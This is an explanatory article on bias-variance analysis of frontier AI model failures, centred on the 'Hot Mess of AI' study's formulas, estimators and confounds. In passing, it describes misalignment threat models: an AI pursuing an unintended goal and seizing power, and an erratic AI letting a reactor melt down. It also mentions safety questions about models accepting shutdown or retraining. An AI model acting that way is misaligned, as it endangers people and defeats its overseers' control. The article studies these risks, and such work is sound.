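# Bias and variance in the failures of frontier AI models, and what they show about coherence

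## What does it mean to split a model's failures into bias and variance?

The bias–variance decomposition is a statistical method that divides a predictor's error into a part that repeats and a part that changes. Statisticians developed it to study how models learn from data. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used it instead to ask whether capable AI models fail in the same way each time they fail.

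A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, rarely produces the same response twice. It builds a response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. If someone asks the model the same question 30 times, each response comes from a separate series of draws. Some of the responses may be wrong, and the wrong ones may or may not agree with each other.

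Three imaginary models each answer a word problem 30 times, and none ever gives the correct answer, 10. The first answers 14 every time. The second answers 14 in half of its runs and 6 in the other half. The third answers 14 in 20 runs and 8 in the other 10. All three have an accuracy of zero, but their average answers differ. The first model averages 14, the second averages exactly 10, which is the correct answer, and the third averages 12.

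| Answers in 30 runs (correct answer: 10) | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Variance / Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 every time | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 14 in 20 runs, 8 in 10 runs | 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
| 14 in 15 runs, 6 in 15 runs | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

A *task* is a single question or assignment, and its *target* is the outcome that counts as correct or intended, here the number 10. A *sample* is one complete answer, or one complete run if the task involves a series of actions, by a fixed model. *Bias* is the part of the error that remains when the samples are averaged. For the model that always answers 14 it is 4, and it has nothing to do with prejudice. *Variance* is the part of the error due to samples differing from one another; in the example it is the average squared distance between the samples and their own average. *Total error* is the average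 squared distance between the samples and the target. Once the bias is squared as well, the parts add up:

Error = Bias² + Variance

The answer letters on a multiple-choice test can't be averaged, so the formulas for such tests use probabilities instead. The sum still has the same form.

The quantity that matters most in what follows is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

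The share of error due to variance runs from 0, where all of the error repeats, to 1, where all of it varies. Failures are *variance-dominated* when this share exceeds one half. The first version of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the share "incoherence", but the abstract of the conference version calls it "error incoherence". The longer name is safer because the share differs from *goal coherence*, the degree to which a system's behaviour serves one stable set of goals.

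Error-incoherence is variance's share of total error, so it doesn't measure how often or how badly a model fails. If a developer improves a model so that Bias² drops from 8 to 1 and variance from 8 to 3, total error falls from 16 to 4, yet error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Hägele and colleagues chose a ratio to separate the kind of failure from the rate of failure when they compared models of different ability. Readers who take a rising ratio to mean a worsening model will misread many of their results.

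### From retraining a model to asking it again

In classical statistics, the randomness comes from the training data. A researcher trains a model on a random sample of data, records its prediction for a new input, and then repeats the procedure with other samples. Bias is the difference between the models' average prediction and the truth. Variance is the spread of the predictions around that average, and it measures how much the prediction depends on which sample the researcher drew.

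Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, applied this procedure to simple neural networks. For each network size, they randomly redrew the training set 50 times and trained a separate network on each version. They also retrained networks on the same data with different random seeds, which determine a network's initial weights, to separate the variance due to the data from the variance due to training. Since an influential 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues, the accepted view had been that more complex models have lower bias but higher variance. Neal and colleagues found that both fell as their networks grew wider. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on separate portions of a dataset and found that bias fell steadily with width,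 while variance rose to a peak and then fell.

Hägele and colleagues took their main formula from Yang and colleagues but changed the source of the randomness. They sampled one trained model at least 30 times on each task without retraining it, using a new seed for each sample. On the multiple-choice tests, they also varied the example questions and answers that opened the prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting. They used ten different sets of examples and took three samples with each. Part of the variance on those tests therefore reflects sensitivity to the examples and would not appear if a user entered exactly the same prompt 30 times.

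Bias and variance change meaning when the randomness comes from repeatedly sampling a fixed model instead of from different training sets. Suppose a model has learned a false belief about a chemical reaction from a few bad pages in its training data. The mistake counts largely as variance in the classical set-up, where other training sets lack those pages, but as bias with a fixed model, where it appears in sample after sample. The bias term includes everything that training has firmly settled, by design or by accident, and variance covers only what is still open when the model starts to answer. Classical findings about model size, such as the peak that Yang and colleagues observed, are therefore not direct predictions of how a large language model will behave under repeated sampling.

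Classical treatments also include a third term for noise in the correct answers. Hägele and colleagues set it to zero, which amounts to assuming that the answer keys contain no mistakes.

### Why safety researchers took up the method

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns *misalignment*, in which a system pursues, with great competence, a goal its makers did not intend. The stock example is a machine that tries to maximise paperclip production at the expense of everything else. Such a system might seize power, since power is useful for almost any goal. For this to happen, the system must have a wrong goal, keep it, and act on it effectively over a long series of steps.

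In the other picture, failure resembles an industrial accident. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI system in charge of a nuclear power plant that gets distracted by French poetry while the reactor melts down. The system isn't trying to cause a meltdown, and on another day it might have run the plant without trouble. The harm could be just as great, but the remedies would probably differ. Independent checks and repeated attempts can catch an erratic error, but they do much less against one that is the same each time.

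The decomposition offers a way to quantify the contrast, with bias representing the consistent pursuit of an unintended goal and variance representing erratic behaviour. This correspondence is only approximate, because ignorance also produces bias. A model that has learned a wrong date will repeat it in all 30 samples without pursuing any goal. A large bias term is therefore weak evidence of a wrong goal unless other evidence points to one.

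In one example of high variance, Hägele and colleagues asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 a two-option question about being disconnected, and its choice flipped between A and B on almost every sample. They picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, so it isn't typical. But a tester who asked only once would have come away with a definite but misleading impression of the model's attitude to being switched off.

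The study tests a hypothesis that goes back to a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, later the study's last-named author. His "hot mess theory" held that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. He supported it with a survey in which some people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, while others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but this result is based on the opinions of 11 raters.

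### The central study, its models and its tests

*The Hot Mess of AI* was an attempt to replace those opinions with measured errors. Alexander Hägele and Aryo Pradipta Gema led the work in summer 2025 as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, together with Henry Sleight, Ethan Perez and Sohl-Dickstein. Perez and Sohl-Dickstein work at Anthropic. The preprint appeared in January 2026, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, included the paper in its 2026 programme. The team released its code and data, which matters a little more than usual because one of the tested models was Anthropic's own.

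The study mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models in several sizes from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hägele and colleagues describe these as frontier models, meaning among the most capable available, at the time of the research. The study's figures describe the systems of mid-2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, and new measurements would be needed to show whether the same patterns hold for them.

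All four are *reasoning models*. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train such models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning length* is the number of tokens a model produces before its final answer. A *reasoning budget* is a setting that allows or asks for more or less reasoning. Users can choose low, medium or high for o3-mini and o4-mini, and for Claude Sonnet 4 the researchers set limits from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Two samples on the same task at the same budget can differ considerably in length, and this *natural variation in length* is related to error differently than the budget is.

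The researchers needed tasks with a clear target, because bias has no meaning without one. Four sets of tasks supplied most of the data:

- GPQA is a multiple-choice test of scientific reasoning at graduate level.
- MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled from practice exams and similar sources, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law; the study used 100 questions per subject.
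- SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software: Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 problems from 12 public code repositories, and a solution counts only if the changed program passes its tests.
- The model-written safety questions ask a model about its own inclinations, for instance whether it would accept a change to its training objective, and the target is the answer that the dataset labels as the aligned one.

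For SWE-bench, the study used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), OpenAI and the benchmark's makers produced this subset because the original set contained vague problem descriptions and tests so specific that they interfered with evaluation. Unlike in the question-and-answer tests, the model works as an *agent* on these tasks. It issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, so one sample is an entire working session.

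Despite the collection's name, Hägele and colleagues took the safety questions from the portion written by humans, which they considered higher quality. The answers are self-reports, so a model that gives the approved answer about shutdown in all 30 samples might still act otherwise in a real deployment. The researchers also ran a version of these questions without answer options, so that models replied in their own words. This version had no single target reply, so they could measure how much the replies differed from each other but not their bias.

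## How are bias and variance calculated from repeated answers?

For a multiple-choice test, researchers first turn each answer into a list of probabilities, one for each option. If the options are A, B, C and D and a model answers B, the list is (0, 1, 0, 0). If C is correct, the target is (0, 0, 1, 0). They can then average these lists and measure the distance between them. Hägele and colleagues did this in three ways, which can give quite different figures for the same answers.

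Suppose that a model answers this question 30 times. It chooses B 18 times, C 9 times, A 3 times and D never. The example is invented, and the calculations based on it are illustrations, not published results. The formulas use these symbols:

- *k* is one of the options, and *K* is the number of options, here 4.
- *y* is the target list: *y*[k] is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.
- *f* is the list from one sample: *f*[k] is the probability it gives to option k.
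- E[…] is the average over all samples, and Σ is a sum over the options.

### Squared error

The Brier score is the squared distance between a sample and the target. Its average is the sum of two parts:

E[Σ (y[k] − f[k])²] = Σ (y[k] − f̂[k])² + E[Σ (f̂[k] − f[k])²]

The left side is the total error. On the right, the first term is Bias² and the second is the variance. f̂ is the ordinary average of the samples, which is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0) in the example.

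Bias² is the squared distance between this average and the target, which is 0.1² + 0.6² + 0.7² + 0² = 0.86. The variance is the mean squared distance between the samples and the average. That distance is 0.26 for each of the 18 Bs, 0.86 for each of the 9 Cs and 1.26 for each of the 3 As, so the variance is 0.54. As a check, the squared distance from the target is 2 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With 21 wrong answers in 30, the total error is 1.40, which equals 0.86 + 0.54. Error-incoherence is 0.54 / 1.40, or 0.39.

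### Cross-entropy and the average of logarithms

For most of their multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues used cross-entropy instead:

CE(y, f) = −Σ y[k] ln f[k]

Since y[k] is 0 for every wrong option, only one term remains, the negative logarithm of the probability that the sample gave to the correct option. The error is 0 if that probability is 1, about 0.69 if it is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. The minus sign is necessary because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. Hägele and colleagues left it out of their equation, as did Yang and colleagues, from whom they took it. This must be a slip in notation, since the terms on the other side of the equation are never negative:

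E[CE(y, f)] = D(y‖f̄) + E[D(f̄‖f)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one list of probabilities differs from another. For two lists p and q, D(p‖q) = Σ p[k] ln(p[k] / q[k]). It is 0 only when the lists are identical. The first term is again the bias term, which the paper labels Bias² to match the other formulas, and the second is the variance.

The average f̄ differs from the ordinary average f̂. To obtain it, a researcher averages the logarithms of the probabilities, converts the results back, and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

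f̄[k] = exp(E[ln f[k]]) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerators over all options. With this definition the two parts add up exactly. Taking the negative logarithm of f̄ for the correct option gives

−ln f̄[correct] = −E[ln f[correct]] + ln Z

The left side is the bias term, and the first term on the right is the total error. The difference between them, −ln Z, is the variance, which equals the average KL divergence from f̄ to the samples. The terms would not cancel this way if f̄ were an ordinary average.

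Adlam, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences*, give a more general explanation of which average to use. The "average" in a decomposition is the prediction with the smallest average distance to the samples, so it depends on how distance is measured. It is the ordinary mean for squared distance and a mean taken over logarithms for KL divergence. Both measures are *Bregman divergences*, meaning the gap between a bowl-shaped function and one of its tangents. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, a manuscript dating from 2013, showed that every Bregman divergence has an exact bias-variance decomposition.

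Logarithms create one difficulty. A sample that answers B gives C a probability of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a single wrong letter would make the error infinite. Hägele and colleagues therefore applied *smoothing*, adding a tiny number δ to every probability and rescaling:

smoothed f[k] = (f[k] + δ) / (1 + Kδ), with δ = 10⁻¹²

The natural logarithm of 10⁻¹² is about −27.63. In the example, each wrong letter now has an error of 27.63 and each right letter an error of almost 0, so the total is 0.7 × 27.63 = 19.34. The average logarithm is −0.4 × 27.63 for B, which 40% of the samples did not choose, and −0.7 × 27.63 for C, which 70% did not choose. When these are converted back from logarithms, B outweighs C by about 4,000 to 1, so f̄ is almost entirely B. The variance is 0.4 × 27.63 = 11.05 and the bias term is 0.3 × 27.63 = 8.29.

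The factor 27.63 appears in every term and disappears from the ratio:

Error-incoherence = (1 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.57

The 0.6 is the fraction of samples that gave the most common answer, and the 0.3 is the fraction that gave the correct one. If δ were 10⁻⁶, the bias term, the variance and the total error would all be about half as large, but the ratio would still be 0.57. So for models that answer in letters, the absolute KL values mainly depend on the choice of δ, and only the ratio is informative. When the correct letter is also the most common answer, the ratio is practically 1, even if the model makes few mistakes.

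### When models state probabilities

Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini answered the multiple-choice questions in two formats, one where they chose a letter and one where they gave a probability for each option. The main figures come from the probability format, which Hägele and colleagues used to let the models express uncertainty other than by switching answers. Sonnet 4 and o3-mini almost always followed the probability format, while o4-mini broke it in 0.9% to 1.8% of responses, depending on its reasoning budget. Qwen3 apparently answered in letters only.

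The answer format can shift error between bias and variance. If a model gives the probabilities (0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0) in all 30 samples, its average is the same as in the example with letters, but its variance is 0 and all of its error is bias. The same uncertainty between B and C counts as variance when the model switches letters and as bias when it gives the same probabilities each time, so error-incoherence measured with letters can't be compared directly with error-incoherence measured with stated probabilities.

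Smoothing also matters more in this format, because 27.63 no longer cancels. Suppose that 29 samples state (0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and one states (0.1, 0.8, 0, 0.1). The odd sample raises the KL error from 1.20, all of it bias, to 2.08, of which 1.90 is bias and 0.18 is variance. One sample in 30 has raised the supposedly repeatable part of the error by more than half, because a logarithmic average is very sensitive to values near 0. The Brier figures barely change, with Bias² rising from 0.76 to 0.78 and the variance from 0 to 0.006. Hägele and colleagues found the same trends with both measures and report results for both formats, which is therefore reassuring.

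When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers before calculating the KL terms, the bias fell slightly instead of staying constant, which they attributed to smoothing. Smoothing may not be the whole explanation, because they averaged the probabilities, and Adlam and colleagues show that keeping the KL bias constant generally requires averaging their logarithms.

### Counting answers as right or wrong

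The simplest measure of error, 0/1 loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its average in the example is the error rate, 0.7. Hägele and colleagues decompose this loss using the method in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss* (Domingos, 2000). The method uses the most common answer instead of the average answer, because the most common answer disagrees with the fewest samples. Bias is 1 if the most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Variance is the fraction of samples that differ from it.

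In the example the commonest answer is B, so bias is 1, and 12 of the 30 samples differ from B, so variance is 0.4. These add up to 1.4, twice the actual error rate. The sum is too large because some of the samples that depart from the wrong answer land on the right one, and this variation *reduces* the error. The formula therefore needs a factor, a, in front of the variance:

Error = Bias + a × Variance

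The factor a is 1 if the most common answer is right, because every other answer is then a mistake. It is −1 if the most common answer is wrong and there are only two options, because the other answer must be correct. Hägele and colleagues give only these two values, but their tests include questions with four options, where an answer can differ from a wrong one and still be wrong. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, an article on the same method, proves that a is then minus the probability that an answer is correct given that it differs from the most common one. In the example, 9 of the 12 answers that differ from the most common one are correct, so a is −0.75 and the error is 1 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.7. Using −1 would incorrectly give 0.6.

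The mistake doesn't affect the study's main findings, because Hägele and colleagues didn't use 0/1 loss to calculate error-incoherence. The value of *a* changes from question to question, so average bias and average variance over a whole test do not add up to the average error. Only Bregman divergences give such exact sums (*Bias-variance decompositions: the exclusive privilege of Bregman divergences*, 2025), and 0/1 loss is not one of them.

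| Method | Central answer | Bias term | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0) | 0.86 | 0.54 | 1.40 | 0.39 |
| KL, δ = 10⁻¹² | almost entirely B | 8.29 | 11.05 | 19.34 | 0.57 |
| 0/1 | B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | not calculated |

The model's failures on this question are variance-dominated by the KL measure but not by the Brier measure, so the label is meaningful only when the measure is named. Comparisons between models or groups of questions are safer, as long as the measure and answer format stay the same.

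### From one question to a whole test

To obtain a single figure for a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variance of all questions and divide it by the sum of their errors:

Error-incoherence = (Variance₁ + Variance₂ + …) / (Error₁ + Error₂ + …)

This differs from averaging the questions' ratios. Suppose we add a second question to the example, and the model answers it correctly 27 times and gives the same wrong letter 3 times. Its Brier variance is 0.18 and its total error is 0.20, a ratio of 0.90. The average of the two ratios is 0.64, but the pooled figure is 0.72 / 1.60 = 0.45. Pooling gives more weight to questions on which the model has more error. It also avoids the undefined ratio, 0 divided by 0, of a question that the model always answers correctly, because that question adds nothing to either sum.

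A pooled figure can hide differences between questions. A value of 0.5 could mean that variance accounts for half of the error on every question, or that a model is entirely consistent on some questions and entirely erratic on others.

### Software tests and free text

Each SWE-bench task has a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the repaired program. Hägele and colleagues recorded the result of each unit test in each run as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a task has T tests and the model attempts it in R runs, then y(r, j) is the result of test j in run r, and p(j) is the fraction of runs that pass test j. The target is a pass on every test, so for one task:

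Error = average of (1 − y(r, j))² over all runs and tests

Bias² = average of (1 − p(j))² over all tests

Variance = average of (y(r, j) − p(j))² over all runs and tests

For a single test with pass rate p, the error is 1 − p, Bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the variance share of the error is p. Suppose a task has four tests: two always pass, one passes in half of the runs and one never passes. The error is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.375, Bias² is 0.3125 and the variance is 0.0625. Error-incoherence is 0.0625 / 0.375, or about 0.17. It is low because most of the error comes from the test that never passes, which has no variance.

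This error, which Hägele and colleagues call *coverage error*, gives partial credit, unlike the official all-or-nothing score. Because the formula uses only test results, two runs that rewrite different files but fail the same tests count as identical. The variance therefore measures inconsistency in outcomes, not in behaviour. When a run reached the limit of 250 messages or one hour, the researchers scored the program as though the model had left it unchanged. Tests that already passed counted as passes, and tests that the repair was meant to fix counted as failures.

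For the open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues removed the reasoning from each of the 30 replies and used an OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-large, to convert the remaining text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They averaged the 30 embeddings for each question and calculated the average squared distance from that mean. This is a variance, as before, but these questions have no target answer, so there is no total error to divide it by. An increase means that the replies have become more varied, which isn't the same as higher error-incoherence. Embeddings also depend on wording, so two refusals in different styles may be further apart than a refusal and an acceptance in similar sentences.

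### How many samples are enough?

The average of 30 samples differs slightly, by chance, from the true average that unlimited samples would give. The measured distance between the average and the target includes this chance error. With R independent samples, the formulas overestimate Bias² by the true variance divided by R, on average. They underestimate the variance by the same amount, because the samples lie closer to their own average than to the true one, so the total error isn't affected.

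The Brier terms have unbiased estimators, although Hägele and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, none exist for either their KL or their Brier terms. Because the Brier score is a squared distance, the variance can be corrected as in introductory statistics, by multiplying it by R / (R − 1). Subtracting the result from the total error gives Bias². Yang and colleagues had already used this correction for squared error. In the 30-sample example, it raises the Brier variance from 0.54 to 0.559, lowers Bias² from 0.86 to 0.841, and raises error-incoherence from 0.386 to 0.399.

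The correction always multiplies the share by R / (R − 1), which raises it by 3.4% of its value for 30 samples, 11% for 10 and 50% for 3. It is minor in a study with 30 independent samples per question, and it does not affect comparisons between groups with the same number of samples. It works best for pooled figures, because the corrected Bias² for a single question can be negative, as it would be for the imaginary model that split its answers evenly between 14 and 6.

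Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, showed that simple frequency-based estimates of the terms for 0/1 loss are biased. Yang and colleagues could not find an unbiased estimator for the KL terms. Estimates of the KL terms also understate variance and overstate bias. The size of this error depends on the probabilities and no fixed factor removes it, but more samples reduce it.

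Hägele and colleagues tested whether 30 samples were enough by collecting 100 samples per GPQA question from o3-mini at its medium reasoning budget. They then used bootstrapping, drawing random sets of different sizes from these samples and recalculating bias and variance for each set. The averages over all GPQA questions settled at around 30 samples. The values for single questions did not necessarily settle by then, because rare answers kept appearing in further samples. A claim that a model is erratic on a single question therefore needs more samples per question than a claim about a whole test.

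Their check dealt only with *prediction noise*, the variation in a model's answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes this from *data noise*, which arises because a test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Repeated sampling reduces the effect of prediction noise but not data noise, so even a perfectly stable figure for GPQA might differ for another set of equally hard science questions.

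### Variance from the prompt and variance from sampling

The correction above assumes 30 independent samples. The samples for the safety questions came from repeating the same question, but those for GPQA and MMLU came from 10 prompts, each with a different set of example questions and each sampled three times. Samples that share a prompt may resemble each other more than samples from different prompts.

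The *law of total variance* separates the two sources:

Total variance = average variance among answers to the same prompt + variance of the average answer between prompts

The first part is sampling variance and the second is prompt variance. Adlam and colleagues prove that the law also holds for KL variance if the averages are averages of logarithms.

The 18 Bs, 9 Cs and 3 As in the example can be spread across the ten prompts in different ways that give the same bias², variance and error-incoherence. In one arrangement, the model answers B all three times to six prompts, C all three times to three prompts and A all three times to the last. Its answer to a given prompt never changes, so all of the Brier variance of 0.54 is prompt variance. In another, three prompts each produce one A, one B and one C, six produce two Bs and a C, and the last produces three Bs. Here, 0.47 of the 0.54 is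 variance within prompts. The remaining 0.07 is prompt variance, which is less than chance alone would typically produce with three answers per prompt.

Whether an error repeats depends on what the researcher allows to change. With one fixed prompt, the two models behave very differently. The first would give the same answer every time, and that answer would usually be wrong. If a researcher calculated Bias² and variance separately for each prompt and then averaged the results, Bias² for this model would be 1.40 and the variance 0. Adlam and colleagues prove that, in general, holding one source of randomness fixed increases the average bias and reduces the average variance by the same amount.

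The grouping also affects the finite-sample correction. With 10 prompts and three samples each, the overestimate of Bias² is the prompt variance divided by 10 plus the sampling variance divided by 30. If all of the variance in the example came from prompts, the 30 samples would count as only 10 independent ones, and the corrected share would be 0.43 instead of 0.40. For the same reason, the bootstrap check may slightly understate the uncertainty if it treated the samples as independent.

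Hägele and colleagues did not publish this split. They counted the GPQA questions on which an answer changed with repeated sampling alone, with a change of example set alone, and with both, but these counts do not measure how much of the variance each source contributes.

*What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, 2024) studies sensitivity to prompts more directly. It defines *sensitivity* as the change in a model's predictions between different wordings of the same prompt, and *consistency* as how similarly the model treats different items in the same class. Sensitivity resembles prompt variance because it describes how much answers change, whether or not they are right. Consistency has no equivalent among the terms above because it compares different items.

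Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of well-known tests without changing the correct answers, for example by adding typing errors, extra spaces, quotation marks or paraphrases. They recorded whether each model answered each version correctly and split the variance of these results:

Variance of correctness = variance between questions + average variance between versions of the same question

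Differences between versions accounted for roughly half of this variance in most of the open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and for more than about 25% in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On MMLU and GPQA, the two tests for which Hägele and colleagues varied the prompts, these differences accounted for more than half across the models. Prompt variance could therefore plausibly make up a substantial part of the error-incoherence reported for those tests. We can't calculate how much from these results, because adding typing errors and stray quotation marks is a different kind of change from using a new set of worked examples.

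The shares in *Brittlebench* also have a different denominator, the total variance in correctness. The part of this variance that lies between questions is not bias, since it includes the contrast between questions a model always gets right and those it always gets wrong. If a model answered every two-option question correctly in exactly half of the versions, all of the variance would lie between versions of the same question, so their share would be 1. But the model's error-incoherence would be 0.5, because its average answer would still be halfway between right and wrong.

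Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so a changed result could come from the new wording or from the random choice of tokens. They therefore describe their prompt share as an upper limit. This limit is probably closer to the true share for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at a temperature of zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness in token choice. Separating the two sources requires at least two answers to each prompt, as in the design of Hägele and colleagues.

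## What else can change the variance share besides how a model fails?

On a task with only two outcomes, success and failure, error-incoherence depends only on the success rate, even though Hägele and colleagues designed it to describe the kind of failure, not how often a model fails. They do not discuss this consequence of their formulas. The identities and invented examples below are derived from those formulas, not taken from published results.

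### The success rate on a single task

Suppose that a model completes a task with probability p, and that a success scores 1 and a failure 0. As for a single unit test, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so:

Variance / Error = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a two-option question, the Brier score doubles both the bias and variance terms, so their ratio doesn't change. A model that repairs a bug in 27 of 30 runs has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that repairs it in 3 of 30 has 0.1. A pass-or-fail score doesn't record whether the failed runs all contain the same mistake or have nothing in common. On such a task, "variance-dominated" only means that the model succeeds more than half the time.

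When a question has more than two options, wrong answers can also differ from one another. If the model answers with a single letter, the Brier share becomes:

Variance / Error = p + (1 − p) × d / 2

Here d is the probability that two wrong answers picked at random are different letters. Unlike p, it describes how the model fails. In the earlier example with 18 Bs, 9 Cs and 3 As, where C was correct, p is 0.3 and d is 0.24. The share is 0.39, of which 0.30 comes from the success rate and only 0.09 from disagreement among the wrong answers.

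The KL measure is less closely tied to the success rate, but for one-letter answers its variance share jumps to almost 1 once the most common answer is right. If a model answers a two-option question correctly in 60% of its runs, the Brier share is 0.6 and the KL share is 1. If it answers correctly in only 40%, the Brier share is 0.4 and the KL share is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. So by the KL measure, a model's failures on a two-option question come mostly from variance once it answers correctly in more than a third of its runs.

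These identities apply to the software tests, Qwen3's letter answers and the multiple-choice safety questions. They do not apply to answers given as probabilities, which were used for the main GPQA results for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. For those answers, the average probability does not determine the variance share. On a question with two options, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 0.6 in every run has a Brier share of 0. If it alternates between 0.9 and 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but the share is 0.36.

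### How success rates are spread over a test

On a whole test, the ratio also depends on how the success rates differ between questions. The table shows three imaginary models, each with 50% accuracy on a test of ten two-option questions. Each answer scores 1 or 0.

| Success rates | Bias² | Variance | Variance / Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 100% on five questions, 0% on five | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
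| Model B: 90% on five questions, 10% on five | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Model C: 50% on all ten questions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The general rule for tasks with two outcomes is:

Pooled share = m − V / (1 − m)

The average success rate is m, and V is the variance of the success rates between questions. Model B has an m of 0.5 and a V of 0.16, so its pooled share is 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. The pooled share can never exceed the average success rate, and it falls towards 0 as the success rates on individual questions move towards 0% and 100%.

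For SWE-bench, the pooled share is the average of the unit tests' pass rates, weighted by the error each test contributes, so tests that always pass have no weight. If one test passes in 90% of runs and another in 10%, the share is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, although the plain average of the pass rates is 0.5. Hägele and colleagues first average over the tests within each task, so a test also counts for more if its task has few other tests.

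The choice of questions can therefore change the variance share without any change in the model. Suppose a model always fails five questions and gets another five right in half of its runs. Its variance share is 0.17. Removing the five questions that it always fails raises the share to 0.5.

Making a test harder can raise or lower the variance share. If Model C's success rate falls from 50% to 20% on every question, its share falls from 0.5 to 0.2. For a model that always answers nine questions correctly and always fails the tenth, all of the error is bias. If that model's success rate on the nine drops to 90%, its accuracy falls from 90% to 81% and its share rises from 0 to 0.43. Lower accuracy therefore does not automatically raise the share, and a higher share on harder questions does not show that the model has begun to fail in a different way.

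### Wrong answer keys

The formulas measure error against the answer key. If the key is wrong and a model gives the true answer in every run, all of its apparent error is bias.

Wrong answer keys affect the variance share more as real errors disappear, and a few of them can reverse its trend. Suppose that 5 of 100 two-option questions have a wrong key and that a model always gives the true answer to those 5. If it is right 60% of the time on each of the other 95, its measured Brier variance share is 0.53. If its accuracy on those 95 then rises to 95%, the measured share falls to 0.46. With a corrected key, the share would have risen from 0.60 to 0.95.

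Other faults in a question can add variance instead. If two options are equally correct and the model alternates between them, half of its answers are marked wrong and the Brier share is 0.5.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) looked for such faults in MMLU in their paper *Are We Done with MMLU?*. Gema is also the second author of *The Hot Mess of AI*. Fourteen experts checked 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and the team estimated that 6.49% of the questions in the full test contain errors. These errors include wrong answer keys, unclear questions, and questions with no correct option or more than one. In virology, 57% of the questions had errors, and roughly three in ten had a wrong key.

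Among the 5,700 checked questions, the rate was over 9%. This is higher than the estimate for the full test, presumably because the sample gives small and large subjects equal weight. Hägele and colleagues also used 100 questions per subject, so the higher rate is probably the better guide to their MMLU data.

Faulty questions can greatly increase measured error. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, scored 57% on all the virology questions but 93% on those without faults. However, faulty questions don't always lower a model's score. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones, perhaps because the models had memorised the published answers in training.

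GPQA is harder to assess because few people can check its questions. It has 448 questions, and according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant fields agreed with the key 65% of the time, or 74% after an adjustment for acknowledged mistakes. The remaining 26% is an upper limit on the share of faulty questions, since experts also make mistakes they never notice. GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, is cleaner because its makers kept only questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly. It probably still contains some faulty questions, because two experts can occasionally agree with a wrong key. Hägele and colleagues collected 17,920 responses per reasoning budget, exactly 40 times 448, so they apparently used the full set, which probably has a higher rate of faulty questions than Diamond.

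For the best current models, a few wrong answer keys could account for much of the remaining error. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard in September 2026 was 95.45%, which means about 9 of 198 answers were marked wrong. If five of those questions had wrong keys and the model gave the true answer to each, the keys would account for more than half of its errors. The models of mid-2025 made more errors, so wrong keys probably distorted their ratios less.

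Some evidence suggests that stronger models converge on answers that differ from the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions with suspicious answer patterns, using a statistical model of test-takers' ability. It flagged 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions where weaker models tended to answer almost at random while stronger ones settled on the same non-key option. The study treats these keys as correct and suggests that the models were misled by options designed to fool non-experts. If repeated runs of each model follow the same pattern, greater ability turns variance into bias on these questions, whether the key or the model is wrong.

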